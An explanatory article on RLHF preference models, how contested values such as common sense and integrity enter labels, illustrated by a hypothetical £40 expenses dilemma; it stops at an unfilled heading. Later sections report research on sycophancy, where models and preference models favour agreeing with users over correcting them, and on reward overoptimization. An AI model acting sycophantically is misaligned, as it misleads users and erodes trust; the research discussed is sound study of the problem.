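# Preference models and contested value judgements in reinforcement learning from human feedback

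## What a preference model is and where value judgements enter

A preference model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a reply and scores the reply by how likely people are to prefer it. Chatbot developers train one on records of people's choices between replies, then use its scores to train the chatbot. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Many papers call the network a reward model, but *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, uses the term "preference model".

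The method exists because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good reply, but people can recognise one. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. Developers therefore ask people, called labellers, to compare replies by a criterion such as helpfulness, common sense or integrity. People use these words confidently but disagree about which conduct deserves them, and the preference model has to turn the labellers' choices into a single number.

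### From raw text to a trained chatbot

Training begins with pretraining, in which a developer adjusts a network on an enormous body of text until it predicts well what comes next. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but has no particular tendency to answer questions usefully. Coyne (2026) notes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that such a model tends to reproduce the patterns in its data, including harmful and biased speech. Developers then train the base model further. For example, to make InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT, OpenAI first trained the base model GPT-3 to imitate answers that hired labellers had written, using about 13,000 prompts (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

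The next stage is collecting comparisons. For each of some 33,000 prompts, OpenAI's labellers ranked between four and nine replies. Each pair of replies in a ranking counts as one comparison, so ranking four replies yields six comparisons and ranking nine yields thirty-six. Anthropic's labellers held live conversations with a language model. At each turn they picked the more helpful and honest of two replies, and the conversation went on from there. In separate sessions, the labellers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply.

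Engineers typically make the preference model by taking a copy of a language model and replacing its last layer, which produces words, with one that produces a single number. They run both replies in a comparison through the network and adjust it so that the reply the labeller chose scores higher. After enough comparisons, the network can also score replies that no person has seen. Only the difference between two scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change the model's predictions. A large difference is a confident prediction that a labeller would pick the higher-scoring reply.

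Ouyang and colleagues tested how well such predictions carry over to new people by dividing their labellers into five groups, training preference models on four and testing them on the one left out. The models predicted 69.6 per cent of the left-out group's choices, compared with 72.4 per cent for labellers whose choices were used in training. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Labellers agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time, so the models predicted a labeller's choices almost as well as another labeller would have.

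In the last stage, the preference model judges replies in place of people. The language model being trained, known as the policy, writes a reply to a prompt, the preference model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts for this stage, without any human labels. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, because too much optimization for the score can lead to replies that score well for the wrong reasons. Bai and colleagues showed this drift by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate preference model on each half. They trained a policy against one model and used the other as an independent check. The two models' average scores stayed close up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training gave higher scores.

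The effect on the finished chatbot can be large. OpenAI's labellers preferred replies from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to replies from GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

Some developers now leave out the separate preference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method of the same name (DPO) that trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without reinforcement learning. It relies on a mathematical link between any scoring rule and the policy that would do best under it. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that this link lets one recover the score from the policy, while a fixed reference model serves the same purpose as the penalty. According to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), both RLHF and DPO use human preference data, but DPO uses it more directly. The judgements that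 went into the comparisons therefore reach the policy under either method, so Coyne extends almost all of his analysis of RLHF to DPO.

### Value judgements and contested concepts

A value judgement is a claim about what is better or worse that the facts alone do not settle. For example, "This reply gives the better advice" is a value judgement, whereas "This reply recommends a private conversation" is a factual claim that anyone can check by reading the reply.

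Philosophers have long debated the distinction between facts and values, and not all of them accept it in its simple form. Many readers take David Hume to hold that purely descriptive statements never entail an evaluative one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* recounts Philippa Foot's 1958 objection that if a remark causes offence by showing a lack of respect, one cannot consistently deny that it is rude, and yet "rude" is a criticism. R. M. Hare replied that the same reasoning would take us from the fact that a man is German to an ethnic slur and the contempt it expresses. Whoever is right, preference data raises a difficulty because two labellers can agree about everything that happened and everything the replies contain, and still rank the replies differently.

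Philosophers call words like "rude" thick because applying them seems to involve both evaluation and non-evaluative description, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*. When we call someone "courageous", we praise her and describe her as willing to face risk, whereas calling her "good" praises her but describes very little. "Common sense" and "integrity" are also thick. When we say that advice shows common sense, we recommend it and describe it as sound on ordinary practical matters. When we say that someone has integrity, we express admiration for her and describe her as holding to her principles.

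This makes the words hard to replace with a checklist. John McDowell argued that an outsider who did not understand why people value being "chaste" could not predict where they would apply the word next. If he is right, no list of neutral features ("mentions the employer", "suggests a conversation") will fully replace "integrity" in an instruction to labellers.

Some terms of praise are also contested. The philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced the idea in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) with two remarks about a picture. People who disagree about whether it "is painted in oils" still understand the phrase in the same way, but people who disagree about whether it "is a work of art" may well disagree about the proper use of the phrase itself. Gallie held that disputes of the second kind can be genuine, and that respectable arguments and evidence sustain them even though no argument resolves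 them.

Gallie's main illustration is a bowling game, something like skittles, with no points or official judges, in which the champions are the side that plays best. One team concentrates on speed and another on direction. Every team needs some of each skill, because no one can bowl with speed alone, but supporters weigh the skills differently and so hail different champions. The example meets Gallie's conditions. "Champions" is a word of praise for an achievement with several parts. People can rank those parts differently without contradicting themselves, and nobody can predict what will look excellent in new circumstances. People who use the word also know that others contest their use of it, and they have some appreciation of their opponents' standards.

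Gallie anticipated that a critic could dismiss this as a muddle and argue that fast bowling and straight bowling are two different achievements that happen to share a title. He answered with two further conditions. All sides must trace their use of the word to an exemplar whose authority they accept, and it must be plausible that their rivalry helps to maintain or develop what the exemplar achieved.

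If labellers are merely confused about "integrity", the people collecting comparisons can bring them together with a clearer definition, but if labellers contest the term, a clearer definition favours one side. Gallie's examples of contested concepts were art, democracy, social justice and religious adherence. It is doubtful whether common sense or integrity meets all his criteria, since neither has an obvious exemplar that everyone accepts. For preference models, it is enough to define a contested concept more loosely, as a term of praise whose proper use people dispute even when they agree on the facts.

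### The forty-pound expenses claim

A hypothetical case illustrates the difficulty. A user tells a chatbot that a colleague, who is also a friend, has padded her expenses by £40, and asks what to do. One reply advises talking to the colleague first, and the other advises reporting her openly. Of ten labellers who compare the replies, six choose the one that advises talking first and four choose the one that advises reporting.

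Suppose all ten accept that the claim was false, that she knew it, and that the sum was 40 pounds. Both groups can still appeal to common sense. The six can say that the amount is small, a conversation does no harm, and a formal report is hard to take back. The four can say that keeping quiet about a false claim can implicate you, and that a warning gives a friend time to alter the paperwork.

The ten are split just as evenly over integrity, and none of them is misusing the word. Talking first means telling her directly and giving her the chance to put it right, which is what many people mean by being loyal to a friend. Reporting openly means holding a friend to the same rule as a stranger and being honest with the employer whose money it is.

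In Gallie's championship, the team with the largest and loudest following counts as the "effective" champions, and the other supporters can admit this without conceding that it plays best. Talking first won six votes out of ten, which makes it the effective champion in the same sense. Gallie also thought that a points system would be difficult, if not impossible, to run for such a contest, but a preference model is a points system. Trained on these ten choices, it would tend to score talking first somewhat higher, and the policy would tend to favour talking first when the next user asks.

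A labeller might also have chosen talking first because she suspected an honest mistake. That would be a disagreement about the facts, but the recorded choice would be the same.

### The choices that shape the score

Somebody had to make several decisions before the ten labellers saw anything, and others afterwards. Outsiders can seldom see how developers make these decisions. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, which is one reason the two papers from 2022 still matter.

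Value judgements first enter in the choice of criterion. A labeller who finds the reply that favours talking first more helpful might still think the reply that favours reporting shows more integrity. Criteria can conflict sharply. Bai and colleagues found that preference models trained mainly on helpfulness or mainly on harmlessness did much worse than chance when tested on the other quality. Somebody must then decide which criterion gets priority. Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness to the user during training, but asked labellers to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations.

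Wording matters even when the criterion stays the same. Coyne contrasts asking which reply best fits company policy with asking what most people would find offensive. In the expenses case, a labeller asked "Which reply shows more integrity?" has to guess whether the developer wants her own view, the firm's or the public's. Anthropic largely left its labellers to interpret "helpful" and "harmless", which passed the value judgement to them. Instructions can also affect how the finished chatbot behaves. OpenAI told its labellers to reward humility about what one knows, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly why InstructGPT hedged on simple questions.

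The choice of labellers also involves value judgements. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that some of the labelling depended on value judgements that a contractor's beliefs, cultural background and personal history might affect. Ten labellers from a firm's audit department might well reverse the vote on the expenses claim. The right choice of labellers depends on their role, and Coyne distinguishes three. Labellers may stand in for the designers and answer as the designers would. They may provide evidence, either about some fact or about what the community thinks. Or they may have authority as representatives of the public, in which case the designers have reason to follow their verdict even when they disagree with it.

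The labellers can choose only among the replies they are shown. As Lambert stresses, the winning reply is better than those alternatives but may not be a good answer. All ten labellers might have voted for a reply that advised the user to give the friend a week to correct the claim, and to report it if she did not. If no language model wrote that reply, the data don't show that the labellers would have agreed on it.

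Developers also have to decide how to handle disagreement between labellers. To save money, OpenAI had only one labeller judge most of its comparisons, which hides any disagreement. If one of the ten labellers, picked at random, had judged the expenses replies alone, there would have been a 60% chance of recording a preference for talking first and a 40% chance of recording one for reporting, with no sign in either case that others disagreed. Anthropic let labellers say how strongly they preferred a reply, but discarded the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally. When several people judge the same pair, a developer can keep the proportions or keep only the majority's choice, which makes six to four look like ten to nothing. Neither option is neutral. Ouyang and colleagues doubted that the average preference is always the right target, and suggested giving more weight to members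 of a minority group when a text affects that group most.

The base model is the least visible of these choices. Both the preference model and the policy start from a network trained on a great deal of writing about friends, employers and informers, and any leanings it picked up from that writing are there before the first comparison. If a language model also labels the comparisons by applying written principles, its pretraining shapes those labels too.

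## What "common sense" means and how much of it people share

Asking labellers which of two replies shows more common sense works only if they understand the phrase roughly the same way. People use it to mean at least three things: background knowledge of the world, practical judgement, and moral intuitions that the speaker assumes everybody shares.

### Three senses of the phrase

AI researchers usually use "common sense" to mean background knowledge. In *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?*, Do, Li and colleagues (2024) surveyed how papers in the field define the term. Most follow a 2004 article by Hugo Liu and Push Singh, who meant the millions of basic facts and understandings that most people possess, such as that a lemon is sour. Douglas Lenat, who built an early database of such facts, thought that saying them aloud would probably confuse or insult the listener. Even this definition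 has vague boundaries. Do and colleagues examined two common-sense tests for language models and estimated that 27 per cent of the questions in one, and 56 per cent in the other, depended on knowledge that people would look up, such as whether electrons are smaller than mesons.

The second sense is practical judgement. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, wrote that common sense involves the ability to decide how to achieve goals. Daily Nous' *Common Sense and Philosophical Method* repeats a similar description from philosophy of common sense as a general ability to assess claims and courses of action. People who complain that common sense is rare probably mean this ability, since nobody doubts that other people know everyday facts, such as that lemons are sour.

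The moral sense of the term "common sense" is older than either research programme. The eighteenth-century philosopher James Beattie compiled a list of common-sense beliefs, some of which Liu (2024) quotes in the lecture slides *Whiting and Watts (2024)*. The list includes "I exist", the principle that things equal to the same thing are equal to one another, and the belief that ingratitude ought to be blamed and punished. Beattie gave the last of these, a value judgement, the same standing as a truth of arithmetic.

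In the £40 expenses case, a labeller who takes "common sense" to mean background knowledge has little basis for choosing, because both replies fit what most people know about firms, receipts and awkward conversations. If she takes it to mean practical judgement, she will ask which advice is likely to work out, and her answer may depend on facts such as how the firm treats people who report late. If she takes it to mean moral intuition, she will ask what any decent person would do, and may think the answer too obvious to need a reason. Her recorded choice does not show which question she was answering.

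### How Whiting and Watts measured common sense

Appeals to common sense also tend to be circular, because common sense is defined as what sensible people accept, and sensible people as those who have common sense. *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense* (Whiting and Watts, 2024) avoids this problem by making no assumption about who is sensible. It measures how far people agree about a statement and how well they know that they agree.

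The study began with 4,407 short English statements from seven sources, none of them certified beforehand as common sense. Online participants supplied 1,462, either by completing a sentence or by writing a claim about a given subject. Another 1,278 came from ConceptNet and ATOMIC, two collections of everyday knowledge that AI researchers use. The rest came from places where people appeal to common sense to persuade or advise: 290 from news articles, 668 from American political campaign emails and 709 from books of aphorisms. The statements ranged from "A ball is round" to "Without craftsmanship inspiration is a mere reed shaken in the wind".

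Whiting and Watts then recruited 2,046 raters and gave each of them 50 randomly chosen statements. Raters said whether they agreed with each statement and whether they thought most other people would. According to Liu, they also picked a reason for each answer from a fixed list and said whether they thought the statement was common sense. This produced 102,300 ratings, about 23 per statement.

The first two answers determine the score. Let *p* be the share of raters who agree with a statement. Its consensus score is

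*c* = 2 × |*p* − 0.5|

which is 0 when raters split evenly and 1 when they all give the same answer. A statement that everybody rejects therefore has as much consensus as one that everybody accepts. The awareness score, *a*, is the share of raters who correctly predicted which side the majority would take. The overall score, which Whiting and Watts call commonsensicality, is the geometric mean of the two:

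*m* = √(*c* × *a*)

A geometric mean is low whenever either part is low, so a statement has to score well on both. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) explain in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* that agreement alone is not enough, because people can rely on shared knowledge when they deal with one another only if each of them knows that the others have it too.

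Suppose ten people rate the statement "Talk to a friend before you report her". Six agree, and nine expect most people to agree. Consensus is 2 × |0.6 − 0.5| = 0.2, awareness is 0.9, and the score is √(0.2 × 0.9), or about 0.42. A real statement from the collection, "Experience is imperative to run a country", scored 0.83. Of its 22 raters, 19 agreed with it and 21 expected others to agree, which gives a consensus of 0.73 and an awareness of 0.95.

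People receive scores in a similar way. A person's consensus score is the share of her statements on which she sided with the majority, and her awareness score is the share on which she correctly predicted the majority view. Her overall score is the geometric mean of the two. Someone who sided with the majority on 40 of 50 statements and correctly predicted the majority view on 45 would score √(0.8 × 0.9), or about 85 per cent. The median person scored 79 per cent and the median statement 70 per cent.

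These scores measure agreement with the group, not whether the group is right. In the example above, the four raters who disagreed would all lose consensus points, however good their reasons. Small samples can also inflate consensus. If a population were divided exactly in half over a statement, a random group of 23 raters would still show an average consensus of about 0.17, because small groups rarely split evenly. The majority can also be narrow. Twelve of 21 raters agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up", so if two of them had changed their minds, most raters would have disagreed.

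### Which claims people share

People agreed most about plainly worded, factual claims. Statements that raters classed as facts scored about 9 points higher on average than those they classed as opinions. Claims about the physical world scored higher than claims about social life, as did literal wording than figures of speech. Liu lists technology, natural science and geography among the high-scoring subjects, and philosophy, social science and religion among the low-scoring ones. CSSLab's *How “Common” is Common Sense?*, a project page from Watts's laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that raters systematically overestimated how far others shared religious beliefs, while their estimates on technical topics were almost perfect on average.

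Claims also scored higher when people wrote them in response to a direct request for common sense than when they came from settings where somebody was using common sense to support an argument. Advice about a friend's expenses is closer to the second kind, and it concerns social life and opinion rather than physical fact. A developer can therefore expect less agreement about it than about whether a ball is round, although the 9-point gap between facts and opinions is an average, and many opinions may still be widely shared.

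The raters' age, gender, education, income and political leaning did surprisingly little to predict their scores. Social perceptiveness and performance on puzzles whose intuitive answer is wrong were better predictors. The researchers measured social perceptiveness with a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes.

Whiting and Watts also asked how large a body of beliefs a group holds in common. By their measure, a population has *pq* common sense when at least a fraction *p* of the people give the same responses to at least a fraction *q* of the claims. This is a strict test because people must match on more than their own view of a claim. CSSLab's *Commonsensicality* explains that a response also includes the person's view of what others think, so each claim allows four possible responses.

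Having every rater judge every claim would have taken about nine million ratings, and the researchers had about 1 per cent of that. They trained a statistical model to predict the missing ratings, then searched for the largest groups of people with matching responses to a sample of 50 claims. About 8 per cent of people shared a quarter of the claims, and almost nobody shared half. By Liu's account, Whiting and Watts thought even these figures were too high, because the predictions tended to overstate agreement. Whiting told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that each person's idea of common sense "may be uniquely their own".

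This result is partly arithmetic. If 80 per cent of people gave the same response to each of twelve unrelated claims, only about 7 per cent would give the majority response to all twelve, so few people may share a whole body of common sense even when each item in it is popular. The score of an individual statement is the better guide to how much labellers will agree when comparing two replies. The collective figure matters more for a finished chatbot, which gives advice on thousands of subjects and may match almost nobody's common sense on all of them.

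The sample limits how far these results generalize. Whiting and Watts recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, over two weeks in September 2022. All but ten of the 2,141 people they first recruited were in the United States. In the final sample, about 80 per cent were white, 62 per cent had at least a four-year degree, and Democrats outnumbered Republicans by nearly two to one. The finding that demographics hardly matter therefore applies to differences among American online workers. Developers can't infer from it whether people in Lagos or Seoul would accept the same statements. The questions also did not specify who "most other people" were, so raters may have been predicting the views of different populations.

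### Scoring language models against people

Language models can answer the same two questions, so researchers can compare them with people without first deciding which answers are correct. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026, peer-reviewed; preprint 2025) did this using the original ratings. They put each of the 4,407 statements to 35 models, asking in separate chats whether the model agreed and whether most people would. They then scored each model exactly like a human rater. To make the comparison fair, they compared a model with each person only on the 50 statements that person had rated.

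Twenty-five of the 35 models scored below the median person. The best, the open model Mixtral-8x22B, scored 82.3 per cent and beat 64.5 per cent of people. Claude 3 Opus beat only about a third of people. People had a slight advantage because their votes helped to decide the majority, but the results held under an alternative calculation designed to remove it. Most of the models date from 2023 and 2024, and the newest, GPT-5, from August 2025, so the ranking is a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

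The comparison with LMArena is more telling for preference models. On this website, users talk to two anonymous models and choose the one they prefer. Among the 24 models rated there, Nguyen and colleagues found no significant correlation between popularity with users and commonsensicality. The estimate was 0.22, where 1 is a perfect match, but with so few models the true figure could be anywhere from slightly negative to fairly strongly positive. The two may still be related, but a developer cannot assume that training a chatbot to win comparisons will also bring it closer to what most people believe.

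The researchers also treated each model as a stand-in for a whole population. If a model gave "yes" a probability of 70 per cent, they counted that as 70 per cent of an imaginary public agreeing, and calculated a score for each statement as before. The best models' scores correlated with the human scores at 0.43. Two random halves of the human sample correlated with each other at 0.60. That is only a modest correlation, but each half had only about a dozen ratings per statement, so noise must have lowered it.

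Many models gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 even where people were divided. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the main cause is training on instructions and human preferences, which pushes a model towards the single answer that earns the highest reward. They did not test this by comparing models before and after such training. If they are right, the training can hide disagreement that was present in the preference data.

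### Moral common sense as a training target

Some researchers have tried to train language models directly on moral common sense. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced ETHICS, a dataset that includes a commonsense morality task. The model reads a first-person account of something the narrator did and predicts whether the narrator clearly should not have done it. Mechanical Turk workers wrote and labelled the short accounts. The longer ones came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong.

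The researchers removed cases that divided people. They had other workers relabel the short accounts and dropped those without strong agreement, and they kept Reddit posts only if at least 95 per cent of voters agreed. RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, reached 90 per cent accuracy on the ordinary test questions after training. On questions the researchers had selected to be difficult for models, it reached 63 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

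The expenses claim, at six votes to four, could not have passed that filter. The accuracy figures therefore measure how well a model predicts moral judgements that hardly anyone disputes. Hendrycks and colleagues left out the disputed cases on purpose, because they wanted to test basic moral knowledge first, and a system that fails on easy cases is not ready for difficult ones. But a developer who used such a model to score every reply would also get scores for the disputed cases. Models were soon used in this way. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), Hendrycks and other colleagues used a model trained on this task to steer agents in text-based games away from harmful actions.

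In 2021 Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, released Delphi, a more ambitious system that answered moral questions in ordinary language with short verdicts such as "it's wrong". They trained it on 1.7 million moral judgements from five existing datasets, including ETHICS. The judgements came largely from American crowdworkers. Jiang and colleagues reported that human evaluators rated up to 92.1 per cent of Delphi's answers as accurate, compared with 52.3 per cent for GPT-3 when it received no examples.

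They also put a version online, and users soon found that its verdicts could depend on phrasing. Adding "if it makes everybody happy" to the description of a terrible act could get the act approved. Despite its high average accuracy, the system made mistakes that no labeller would have made.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argued that Delphi's main problem was that it drew normative judgements from descriptive data, and that better data would not fix this. Its training data recorded what some people thought about various acts, but its output labelled acts as right or wrong. In their view, adding up crowdworkers' opinions does not give the result moral authority, and it tends to present the majority's view as simply correct. They also objected that nobody could hold such a system to account for its verdicts in the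 way they could a person who has to defend her reasons.

Jiang and colleagues replied that Delphi was a research prototype that nobody should use for moral advice, and was meant to describe people's judgements rather than prescribe them. They drew on an early proposal by the philosopher John Rawls to look for moral principles by starting from the considered judgements of competent people. But Rawls had reason to think his judges were careful and impartial, and he still required the principles to survive criticism. Collecting Mechanical Turk workers' judgements of one-line descriptions is at best the first step of that procedure.

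The reply works for a system that only makes predictions, since "Most American labellers would call this wrong" is a testable factual claim. It works less well once somebody uses the prediction as a reward, because the description then becomes a standard in practice. The same applies to a preference model trained on "Which reply shows more common sense?", even if nobody involved claims moral authority for it.

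Later work addressed parts of this criticism. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkir (2022) gave Delphi standard questionnaires about morality and found that, despite some inconsistencies, its answers tended to mirror the principles of the demographic groups that labelled its data. In their 2025 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Jiang and colleagues described Delphi as a system that predicts the moral judgements of US participants, and acknowledged its limited cultural awareness. They also tested a hybrid that combined learned judgements with explicit moral rules.

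*Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that lists the values, rights and duties that bear on a situation and estimates whether each one supports or opposes the action, instead of giving a single verdict. For the expenses claim, it could list loyalty in favour of talking first and honesty in favour of reporting. GPT-4 generated the training data, and human annotators rated about 91 per cent of it as good, but they saw only the considerations GPT-4 had produced. The list also doesn't show how much weight loyalty and honesty should have relative to each other, which a chatbot must decide if it has to recommend one course of action.

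## What "integrity" means and why single comparisons miss part of it

People use "integrity" for both loyalty to a friend and honesty towards an employer, so ten labellers could disagree about the £40 expenses claim without any of them misusing the word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrity*, ordinary talk combines two ideas: that integrity is a relation a person has to herself, a kind of wholeness, and that it is connected to acting morally. Most philosophical accounts develop one of these ideas and neglect the other.

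### The main accounts

Harry Frankfurt gave an influential description of wholeness, although he did not offer it as a definition of integrity. He observed that people have desires about their desires. A student may want both to go to a party and to study, and may also want to act on the desire to study. Frankfurt called someone who acts on the strongest desire of the moment a "wanton". An integrated person decides which desires to endorse, doesn't deceive herself about them and usually acts on them. Frankfurt called this wholeheartedness. One objection is that a used-car dealer who lies to every customer can be wholehearted about it. Cheshire Calhoun also objected that a person with several real and conflicting obligations may lose integrity by resolving the conflict.

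Bernard Williams tied integrity to the commitments that make a person who she is. In his best-known example, George, a pacifist chemist with a family to support, hears of a job in a weapons laboratory. If he turns it down, a keener chemist will probably take it. A utilitarian who only added up the consequences would probably tell George to accept. Williams thought this treated George's deepest convictions as one more item in the sum. Critics reply that people can be deceived about their deepest commitments, and that we also expect integrity in small matters.

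Other philosophers add a moral condition. Elizabeth Ashford requires a sure grasp of one's real moral obligations, so a person who is morally mistaken cannot have what she calls objective integrity. This fits ordinary usage badly, because we often credit people with integrity while disagreeing with them. Mark Halfon requires only that a person try to do what is best and think about it carefully and consistently. He accepts that, on this account, even a genocidal Nazi could have integrity, though he thinks it very unlikely. Lynne McFall takes a middle position, that we grant integrity only to people whose commitments a reasonable person could accept as important. For example, she points out that nobody could say with a straight face that Harold "demonstrates great integrity in his single-minded pursuit of approval".

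In *Standing for Something* (1995), Calhoun argues that integrity is mainly a social virtue. According to Weithman's (1995) review of the article, she rejects three other pictures of integrity: the integrated self, fidelity to one's identity, and keeping one's hands clean. For Calhoun, a person with integrity treats her best judgement as something that ought to matter to other people who are also working out how to live. She therefore doesn't lie about her views, hide them, take them back under pressure or pander to views she thinks bad. She also owes other people's judgement proper respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is hard to say what counts as proper respect, since some of the people we most admire for their integrity held out against enormous pressure to recant.

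### The expenses claim and the sincere fanatic

A labeller who followed Frankfurt could not rank the two expenses replies without knowing more about the user. Reporting would show integrity if the user had thought it through and stood behind it, but not if the user sent the report while half hoping that nobody would read it. A labeller who followed Williams would ask which commitments are central to the user's life, and might decide that £40 doesn't affect them and so integrity is not at stake. Both replies would meet McFall's condition, because reasonable people can accept both loyalty and honest dealing as important. Both also fit Calhoun's account, since each involves telling somebody plainly what one thinks. Her account would count against an anonymous tip-off, or against assuring the friend that the claim was fine while believing the opposite. Ashford's account favours one reply, but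 only for a labeller who already knows which course is right, and that is what the ten disagreed about.

Suppose a colleague reports every error in anyone's expenses, even a misread bus fare, because she sincerely believes this is a sacred duty, and she will listen to no explanation. She is wholehearted and true to her deepest commitment, so on the accounts drawn from Frankfurt and Williams she looks like a model of integrity. Calhoun can deny that the colleague has integrity, because the colleague does not respect anyone else's judgement. McFall separated personal from moral integrity, and was inclined to grant only personal integrity to a lover of literature who kills people to stop them burning books.

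Robert Audi and Patrick Murphy concluded that "integrity" is too imprecise to settle particular cases and recommended using it alongside more specific moral terms. A developer could follow this advice by asking labellers about honesty or loyalty, but choosing which of the two to ask about would already favour one side of the expenses dispute.

It is also unclear whose integrity the labeller is judging. "Which reply shows more integrity?" could refer to the user who follows the advice or the chatbot that gives it. All these accounts were written about people, and a chatbot may have no commitments in Williams's sense. But a developer who wants a chatbot to have integrity can at least ask for the conduct that goes with it: giving the same judgement to different people, stating it openly, and not dropping it merely because somebody objects.

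### What a score for one conversation leaves out

That conduct is spread over many conversations, whereas a preference model scores one reply in one conversation. If *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score for reply *y* in conversation *x*, the total that training tries to raise is

*R* = *r*(*x*₁, *y*₁) + *r*(*x*₂, *y*₂) + … + *r*(*x*ₙ, *y*ₙ)

Each term depends only on its own conversation, so neither term falls if the reply in the second conversation contradicts the reply in the first. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy does not help, because it is also computed one conversation at a time.

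Suppose two users describe the same expenses claim. One writes that any decent person would report it, and the other that only a traitor would report a friend over £40. The preference model gives 1.0 to a response that agrees with the user, and 0.7 to a steady answer that gives both users the same advice for the same reasons. Across the two conversations, the policy scores 2.0 by contradicting itself and 1.4 by being steady, so training favours contradiction. These scores are invented, but the result is the same whenever agreement scores higher than the steady answer.

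The labellers may have done nothing wrong. Each reply is defensible by itself, and a labeller who sees only one cannot tell that the other user received the opposite advice. Like McFall's Harold, a policy trained this way is consistent only in winning approval.

Pressure within a conversation is easier to see. Anthropic's labellers, for instance, read each conversation as it unfolded and could notice when the assistant abandoned a position. But they would have needed to know whether the position was right to tell whether the assistant was giving in or correcting an error.

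### Scoring several conversations together

One remedy is to score both conversations at once and subtract something for contradiction:

*S* = *r*(*x*₁, *y*₁) + *r*(*x*₂, *y*₂) − *λd*

Here *d* is 1 if the replies contradict each other and 0 if not, and *λ* is the size of the deduction. In the example, the contradictory replies score 2.0 − *λ* and the consistent replies score 1.4, so the consistent replies score higher once *λ* is more than 0.6. To find *d*, a developer could show a labeller both replies side by side, or could change only the user's stated opinion in a conversation and check whether the advice changes too.

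In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used the second method to test five AI assistants. They asked the assistants to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to maths problems, then repeated the request with an added sentence such as "I really like the argument" or "I really dislike the argument". The comments on the same text were more positive when the user said they liked it and more negative when they said they disliked it. A developer could include a test like this in the training score.

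Comparing every conversation with every other is impractical, since the 31,000 prompts OpenAI used to train InstructGPT would make about 480 million pairs. Somebody would have to pick out the pairs that raise the same question and decide which differences between users justify different advice. For example, if one user's friend has padded her claims twice before, advising that user to report her is consistent with advising other users differently.

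Deducting points for contradiction also rewards consistency of any kind. A policy that gave everyone the same bad advice, or told every user to follow their heart, would lose no points. Neither would the expenses fanatic. Joint scoring can therefore capture the wholeness in Frankfurt's and Williams's accounts, but a developer who wants the moral part of integrity must still judge separately which consistent answers are defensible.

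### Evidence that people reward agreement

The worked case assumes that agreement scores higher than a steady answer. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model tells users what they want to hear, and the 2023 work by Sharma and colleagues remains the starting point for asking whether human preferences encourage it. They took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 describe how the two replies in each differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They then fitted a statistical model to see which features predicted the labellers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive. The effects were modest. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also improved a reply's chance.

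The same researchers tested replies to 266 common misconceptions. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply scored higher 45 per cent of the time. These figures are close to a worst case, because the researchers had picked each agreeing reply as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

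The crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up. Their mistakes therefore show that a well-written falsehood can fool a reader, but they are weak evidence of how people respond to being flattered.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested that more directly. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds with a chatbot set up either to endorse their actions or not to. In a second, 804 people imagined themselves in a dilemma in which Reddit voters had judged the person to be in the wrong, and read a single reply. In both experiments, people rated the flattering replies about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

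Each participant saw only one kind of reply, so participants rated replies rather than choosing between two. The 9 per cent difference is modest, but it favours the reply that did users less good. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published a version in *Science* that added a third experiment and brought the total to 2,405 participants. In that version, people who had discussed their own conflict with the flattering chatbot felt about 25 per cent more in the right than the others did, and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Neither result changed significantly when the chatbot's style was warmer or more machine-like, or when people were told that a human had written the reply.

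One possible explanation comes from the preprint by Cheng and colleagues, in which the flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view. In the expenses case, that person is the friend, who takes no part in the conversation and does not rate the reply.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

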